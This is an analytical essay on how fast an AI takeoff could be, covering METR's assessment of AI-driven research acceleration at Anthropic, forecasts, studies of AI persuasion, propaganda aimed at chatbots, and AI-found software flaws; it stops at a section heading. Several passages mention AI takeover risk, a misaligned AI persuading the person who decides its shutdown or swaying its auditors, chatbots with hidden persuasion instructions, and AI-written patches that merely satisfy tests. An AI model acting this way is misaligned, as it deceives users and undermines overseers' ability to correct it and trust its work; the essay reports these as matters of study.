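To predict how long takeoff will last, forecasters need to know how much AI already speeds up AI research. Until late 2026, most of the public evidence came from programmers' estimates of their own productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used Anthropic's internal data instead. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

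### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try those models itself.

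The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not METR's choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also drew on other evidence, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Some METR team members disagreed with the conclusion.

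When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could still argue for that explanation. Including the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

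METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

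### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can see the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the 80 percent and on what might slow progress down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These two judgements matter most for takeoff speed. Better AI could raise the pace again if AI caused it to double, but if the cause was Anthropic hiring more people, the pace will not keep rising unless the company keeps hiring faster.

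One reason to trust METR is that it does not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's public estimate was also lower. In an August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible.

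Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold, which the company reaches if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold because of progress it expected, not progress it had observed.

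### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get four units instead of two while computing still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because AI may not explain the whole speed-up.
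2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and the number of experiments stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary increase might be about ten times.

The second step depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which the parameter ρ represents. At Davidson's value of −0.5, a two- to threefold speed-up in software would need about 6 to 42 times the labour. At −2, no amount of labour would be enough. So if METR is right about AI's role, either a shortage of computing slows research less than some people feared, or AI is also helping researchers choose better experiments.

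In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, framing and imprecise questions. And in METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The match between Cotra's ten and the staff's twelve therefore only weakly supports either figure.

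### Why the pace is getting harder to measure

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete about half the time. Measuring it requires enough tasks that the best models sometimes fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often estimated how long they would take a person instead of timing someone.

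Even experts who work with these numbers have trouble forecasting them. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate, she thought her prediction was much too low.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that treats every doubling as the same step can be wrong even if METR has timed every task correctly.

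METR tried to address some of these problems in an update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

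Companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. A computer can quickly check code or a mathematical answer, but nobody can tell for months whether a new research direction was a good choice. A researcher's job includes both kinds of task, so gains on the easily checked ones may be a poor guide to when AI can take over the whole job.

These problems could make progress look slower or faster than it is. Once the best models have nearly completed a benchmark, it cannot show how much better the next model is, so it may conceal an acceleration. But scores on a benchmark made only of checkable tasks can rise rapidly while AI's research judgement barely changes.

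### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

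The following month, by contrast, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

Both statements can be true. Suppose that over a year new ideas become harder to find, so the same effort yields 70 percent as much progress, while AI makes researchers 1.4 times as productive. The pace stays almost the same, since 0.7 × 1.4 is 0.98. AI is a major factor because progress would have slowed by 30 percent without it, but the index shows no acceleration. Progress may also have sped up between the October report and the interview. The faster release schedule is poor evidence of this, because a company can divide the same amount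 of progress into more releases.

DeepMind's report is also consistent with METR's assessment. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research than DeepMind, or may have automated more of it. The two companies also used different indexes and compared different periods. A true speed-up of about 1.3 times at both companies could easily be called insignificant and still look closer to 2 in METR's analysis.

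Epoch AI, the research group behind the original capabilities index, tested six recent models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

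*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier Epoch test that measured invention directly. AI agents were asked to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Such results are compatible with a large speed-up, because a model can save people a lot of time without doing a whole job. If a draft is 80 percent right and an expert can fix it in an hour, the expert may finish in an afternoon what used to take a week. METR found this kind of help at Anthropic but did not find AI doing the research alone. Also, Epoch's tests measure how good AI is now, whereas METR estimated how fast it is improving. A model can be worse than an expert now and still improve quickly enough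 to match one within a year.

Epoch's work test suggests that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to useful work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index, but Fable averaged 82 percent on the work tasks and Astra averaged 65 percent. This fits METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks, although one comparison is not enough to confirm it. A 1.9-fold rise in the rate of benchmark progress could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller rise in the rate at which AI becomes useful for research.

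### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply on 10 November, mostly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the assessment implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, since attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI gives 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7. The August forecast, which used Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 percent.

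The forecasters now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

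| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty |
| Extend the exponential growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra index point speeds up software research | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, or July 2027 if all meaningful automation came in the last 12 months |
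| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027, with superintelligence in about a year |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate, reports from Anthropic's staff or Anthropic's automation figures. If progress at Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the forecasts will be wrong together.

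The February date is also fragile, because it comes from the small share of runs in which the model's prediction was close to what METR found. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Some of the simpler methods could instead give dates that are too late. The straight-line forecast of research taste, for example, leaves out any further acceleration from automation.

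It is debatable whether METR's report justifies such a large change. A forecaster who starts with a 4 percent chance that the AI speed-up is at least 1.7 would need to believe that METR's findings were more than 24 times as likely if the speed-up is that large than if it isn't, in order to end up thinking it more likely than not. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, so its report alone may not be such strong evidence. But the 4 percent came from a model that its creators already knew was incomplete, and a surprising result is a reason to trust the model less. Anthropic's automation figures point in the same direction as METR's estimate.

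In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's coding staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster progress in coding. Both forecasters concluded that the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs.

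In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November he thought 2027 likely. Lifland's forecast changed more: in April he expected the automated coder in 2030, but by November he expected the superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. These changes are reasonable responses to new evidence, but forecasts that can move by years within months are too imprecise to justify planning around a single date.

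### Christiano and the sceptics

Paul Christiano was the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, but he recently gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he also warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. His one-in-three figure is at least as aggressive as the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, because superintelligence requires more than beating top experts.

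These are judgements rather than measurements, and many of the people making them have read the same METR report. Cotra explicitly uses METR's assessment as her main evidence that the acceleration has begun. She says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding.

Sceptics doubt that rapid progress on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of research. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them. He said researchers need to do much more work before they fully understand what AI can do. Brinsa says of the Slack polls that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

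METR's estimate already reflects failed experiments and the time people spent waiting for computers, because it measures the finished models. The sceptics' point therefore does not disprove the current acceleration. Their argument is stronger about how much further it can go, since further coding gains will add less and less if AI does not also get better at choosing what to study.

### How long takeoff could last

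The length of takeoff depends on the current pace, how much progress takeoff requires, and whether the pace keeps rising. The table shows how long takeoff would last if it required the equivalent of four or ten years of progress at the pre-October 2025 pace.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Four years' worth of progress | Ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, constant | 37 months | 92 months |
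| 2 times, constant | 24 months | 60 months |
| 2 times at the start, doubling every year | 15 months | 26 months |

The same doubled pace is compatible with a takeoff of either 15 months or five years. METR's assessment makes the top row less likely for Anthropic, but it doesn't distinguish well between the other two rows. One year of faster progress is too short to show whether the acceleration will compound, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about what might stop it.

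A takeoff of between one and five years therefore seems most plausible. A takeoff of several months is a serious possibility, since AI may be much faster when takeoff starts than it is now. But such a short takeoff probably requires AI to become good at the open-ended parts of research, where Epoch and METR still find it weak. A takeoff lasting decades now looks unlikely unless the loop runs into a strong bottleneck or governments and companies slow it down. The evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic is fairly good, but the evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, and very little evidence helps determine whether a takeoff would last months or years.

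## Whether AI manipulation grows with time or with capability

A long takeoff is more dangerous if AI's influence over people grows with exposure, while a fast takeoff is more dangerous if that influence depends mostly on the AI's capability. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of both possibilities.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most direct test of slow exposure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the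 subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers treated a survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical vote. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

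Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion grew over time. This counts against the view that slow exposure is dangerous, but participants had very little exposure. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. On average, participants had two or three such conversations in eight weeks. The sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

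Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Even among people who received at least one of the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their views did not change more.

A company could try to influence users more aggressively, but they might notice. Even with this restrained version, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok conspicuously inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

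Velez and colleagues made persuasion easier than usual by paying people to have at least ten conversations a week and by choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions. Persuasion was also harder in some ways, because participants knew they were in a study and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. The experiment is good evidence that it is hard to reach people with hidden persuasion in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about people who talk to an AI about politics every day for years.

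### AI against expert persuaders

AI is very persuasive once people start discussing a subject with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

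The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Some of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
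| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

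The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is somewhat reassuring about superhuman manipulation, because people can read only so fast, and a future AI would need a different kind of advantage to increase its lead much further.

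The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

21 pence is a small sum, so the result may not extend to larger decisions. Changes in opinion also don't reliably predict what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions and donate money, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Opinions about famous politicians may be harder to change than opinions about policies, but in trials that PsyPost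 describes, a six-minute conversation with AI still moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100, more than campaign advertisements usually do.

### Model size and training

If persuasiveness grows with capability, larger and better models should change more minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

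Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion. The best model tested moved opinion by about 12 points, and adding another 10 at this rate of improvement would take about two million times as much computing. If better software counts the same as more computing, the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute that Davidson thought most likely during takeoff would add about 6 points, which would be a serious gain in persuasive power but would not let AI control what people think.

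But the trend may not hold. The researchers saw it clearly among models they had trained in the same way, but found no reliable link with size among models that AI companies had finished training themselves. How a company trains its model can matter more than the model's size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably of equal size and less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing.

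Persuasive ability can therefore jump without a similar jump in general ability. It can also spread quickly. With extra training aimed at persuasion, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could train a model this way, so a slow takeoff would not limit highly persuasive models to a few companies.

The models that persuaded best usually made the most factual claims, and their claims were less likely to be true. When the researchers combined the most effective conditions, the estimated shift rose to about 16 points, and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have helped, since one model made more false claims when the researchers told it to invent facts but was no more persuasive.

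Adding personal information about the user raised the effect by less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the common fear that personalization makes AI much more persuasive, although the information was limited to things like age, politics and a short explanation of the user's views.

Earlier research had suggested that chatbots were no more persuasive than standard political campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven recent models on more than 19,000 people and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Persuasiveness also varied by the company that trained the model, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive.

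### How quickly the effects fade

The effects of exposure can build up only if they last. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the contests against human experts. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to about zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

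A simple calculation shows why the pattern of fading matters. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each conversation moves their opinion by 10 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives each month. Just after the *n*th conversation, the total shift is

10 × (1 − 0.4<sup>*n*</sup>) / 0.6

The total shift in opinion is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it never exceeds 16.7. Nearly all of the shift happens in the first three months. On these assumptions, a five-year takeoff would change people's opinions hardly any more than a six-month one.

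But real opinions do not seem to fade so steadily. If 40 percent of the AI's effect survived each month, about 1 percent would be left after five months, whereas about 14 percent lasted for five to ten months. If that part is permanent, each conversation leaves a shift of 1.4 points, and monthly conversations would add up to about 17 points after one year and 84 after five. A shift of 84 points is hardly believable on a 100-point scale, so later conversations must eventually add less than the first.

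Nobody has measured how soon that happens. Even the lasting effect of one conversation is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and that experiment would do the most to settle the question.

Some related studies do follow people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people related to AI came mainly from repeated use rather than the models' knowledge of the user. The study was about advice, though, so it does not show that familiarity makes people easier to persuade. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains persuasive conversations held in several waves, which researchers can use to study changes in trust and belief.

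People may also learn to resist AI manipulation. Velez and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which a short lesson about AI helped protect people against political persuasion, and other work showing that a model persuades less when people think it is biased. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not reduced its effect.

### Influence campaigns

A real campaign has to find an audience, whereas researchers running an experiment make sure that the conversation happens. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates whether people receive a message from whether they accept it.

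Most of the AI-assisted campaigns that companies have exposed struggled to reach people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers.

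Operators reached more people when they already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material that a local radio station broadcast every day. Other users prepared stories for Russian state media. Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach came through state media, including radio and television.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the use of AI. In another campaign, described in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*, most of the Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers, but some articles appeared on regional news sites in Argentina.

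OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank with a website full of academic work, most of it copied. Its social media posts received few views, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI also found a China-linked campaign against American data centres, but no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

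These reports include only the campaigns that AI companies catch, sometimes before the campaigns have built an audience. A successful campaign that ran a model on its own computers might never appear in them. A user banned by OpenAI described a Chinese operation that had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that also used locally run models. When ChatGPT refused to help plan an attack on Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it.

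The reports also measure views and followers, which do not show whether anyone changed their mind. Still, they suggest that AI has made political content cheap to produce but has not made it easier to attract an audience. Building an audience takes time, so a slow takeoff may help propagandists more by letting them gain followers than by letting them repeat the same argument to each follower.

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

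Another way to reach people is to plant false stories where chatbots will find them. The "Pravda network" is a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

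In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise this figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, saying that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure wording designed to get past safeguards, and counted some answers that identified the claim as disinformation.

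In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions several times, from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the story was unverified or disputed. Almost all of these citations answered very specific questions that reliable news sources had not covered. The researchers blame such gaps, which they call "data voids", more than deliberate manipulation.

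The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. A propagandist who invents a story that nobody else covers has created a data void, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Their test was also small, ran on a single day in April 2025 and used models that are now old. Still, it showed that an ordinary user was unlikely to encounter these claims by accident.

A fast takeoff could be worse here. Careful reporting takes time, so if important events came faster, there would be more subjects on which the only detailed account was false. A slower takeoff would give journalists more time to fill these gaps, though it would also give propagandists more time to publish.

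### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can make people's beliefs more accurate. GPT-4 has reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced such beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Their own open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

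However, they also cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. People are bad at telling when they are being misled. In the contests against human experts, how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Whether AI improves public knowledge therefore depends heavily on the companies that train it and the people who instruct it.

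Outsiders can check for some kinds of AI manipulation. A chatbot that pushes a political view has to produce text that favours it, so auditors can ask the same questions regularly and look for changes in the answers. Velez and colleagues suggest such audits as a defence against hidden persuasion. The audits would work less well on a chatbot that behaves differently with a few chosen users than on one that treats everyone alike.

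Correction, like manipulation, is also limited by how many people it reaches. The trials had people discuss their false beliefs, but someone who is sure of a conspiracy theory has little reason to start such a conversation. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. AI could help the public more by answering everyday questions than by trying to change people's minds.

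### Companions, personal data and decision-makers

The human and AI persuaders in these contests were strangers to the people they talked to. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with an AI companion that someone has confided in for years. *Risks from AI persuasion* considered this case the most worrying, and it is also where time would matter most. A companion has many chances to raise a subject, and its user may not want to leave.

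A companion would also have far more information about its user than the models in the 2025 experiments had. Those models gained little from a few facts about a person's age and politics, but years of private messages might reveal what a person fears or whom they trust. The tools Kokotajlo imagined would rely on this kind of information.

Criminals already profit from emotional manipulation. OpenAI banned a group, probably in Cambodia, that used a flirtatious chatbot and human staff to trick Indonesian men into sending money. OpenAI estimates that the group was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, though it could not verify the scammers' own figures. Such scams long predate AI. They show that the average effect of manipulation can be misleading, because a scammer can ignore everyone who is not taken in.

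The same is true of political power. A shift of 1 percentage point across a population may matter only in a close election, but changing the mind of one minister or head of an AI company could matter a great deal. Researchers cannot easily recruit such people for experiments, and paid survey participants have little at stake. This danger probably depends more on capability than on exposure, since an AI system might need to persuade the person who decides whether to shut it down only once. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the related risk that a misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it.

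Most experiments also measure whether people move towards a particular view, so they can miss a general loss of confidence. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less sure of their political opinions for up to 21 days. When the researchers told the AI to strengthen people's opinions, it failed to do so. These results are evidence against the fear that groups will use AI to make their members more loyal, but they raise the possibility that constant exposure to good arguments on every side will leave people unsure what to believe.

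Warnings about manipulation can add to the problem. Alyukov and colleagues point to research in which alarm about disinformation lowered trust in the media and made people more sceptical of credible reports. This distrust could build up over a long takeoff even if the effect of each conversation soon fades.

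## Whether software flaws are fixed as fast as AI finds them

Attack and defence in computer security are both mostly digital, which is why Chan and colleagues thought defenders might keep pace with attackers even in a fast takeoff. Records from 2026 provide a first test of this. AI has made finding software flaws much faster, but many of the people who have to fix them are falling behind.

### From discovery to installation

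A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or shut something down. Fixing one takes several steps. Someone finds a possible flaw, checks that it is real, and reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who look after its code. The maintainers write, test and release a patch. Each user then has to install the patch, and remains at least as exposed as before until they do.

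AI speeds up the first step, finding flaws, the most. A company can run thousands of copies of a model on different pieces of code, and a program crash often reveals a flaw immediately. The last step, installing the patch, depends on the users. A hospital may have to test a patch with its other systems and then wait for a night when it can switch them off, and a better AI model does not shorten that wait.

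Anthropic's figures show where flaws get stuck. In April 2026, the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the results. These are the totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
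|---|---|
| Anthropic's models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they checked, but they had checked only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says that some confirmed flaws have not yet been reported. It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so the maintainers have to check those themselves.

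Handling vulnerability reports can be a lot of work for a small project. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and had yet to assess the other nine. Since late October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public so that more people can help, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *100.000 CVEs*. Attackers can read public reports too, but the project decided to keep its private channel for serious flaws.

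AI can also write patches, but it has been worse at this than at finding flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on fixing six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but a patch is harder to check than a flaw, because one crash is enough to prove that a flaw exists, while a patch can pass a test and still leave other ways to reach the flaw.

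### How a faster takeoff lengthens the queue

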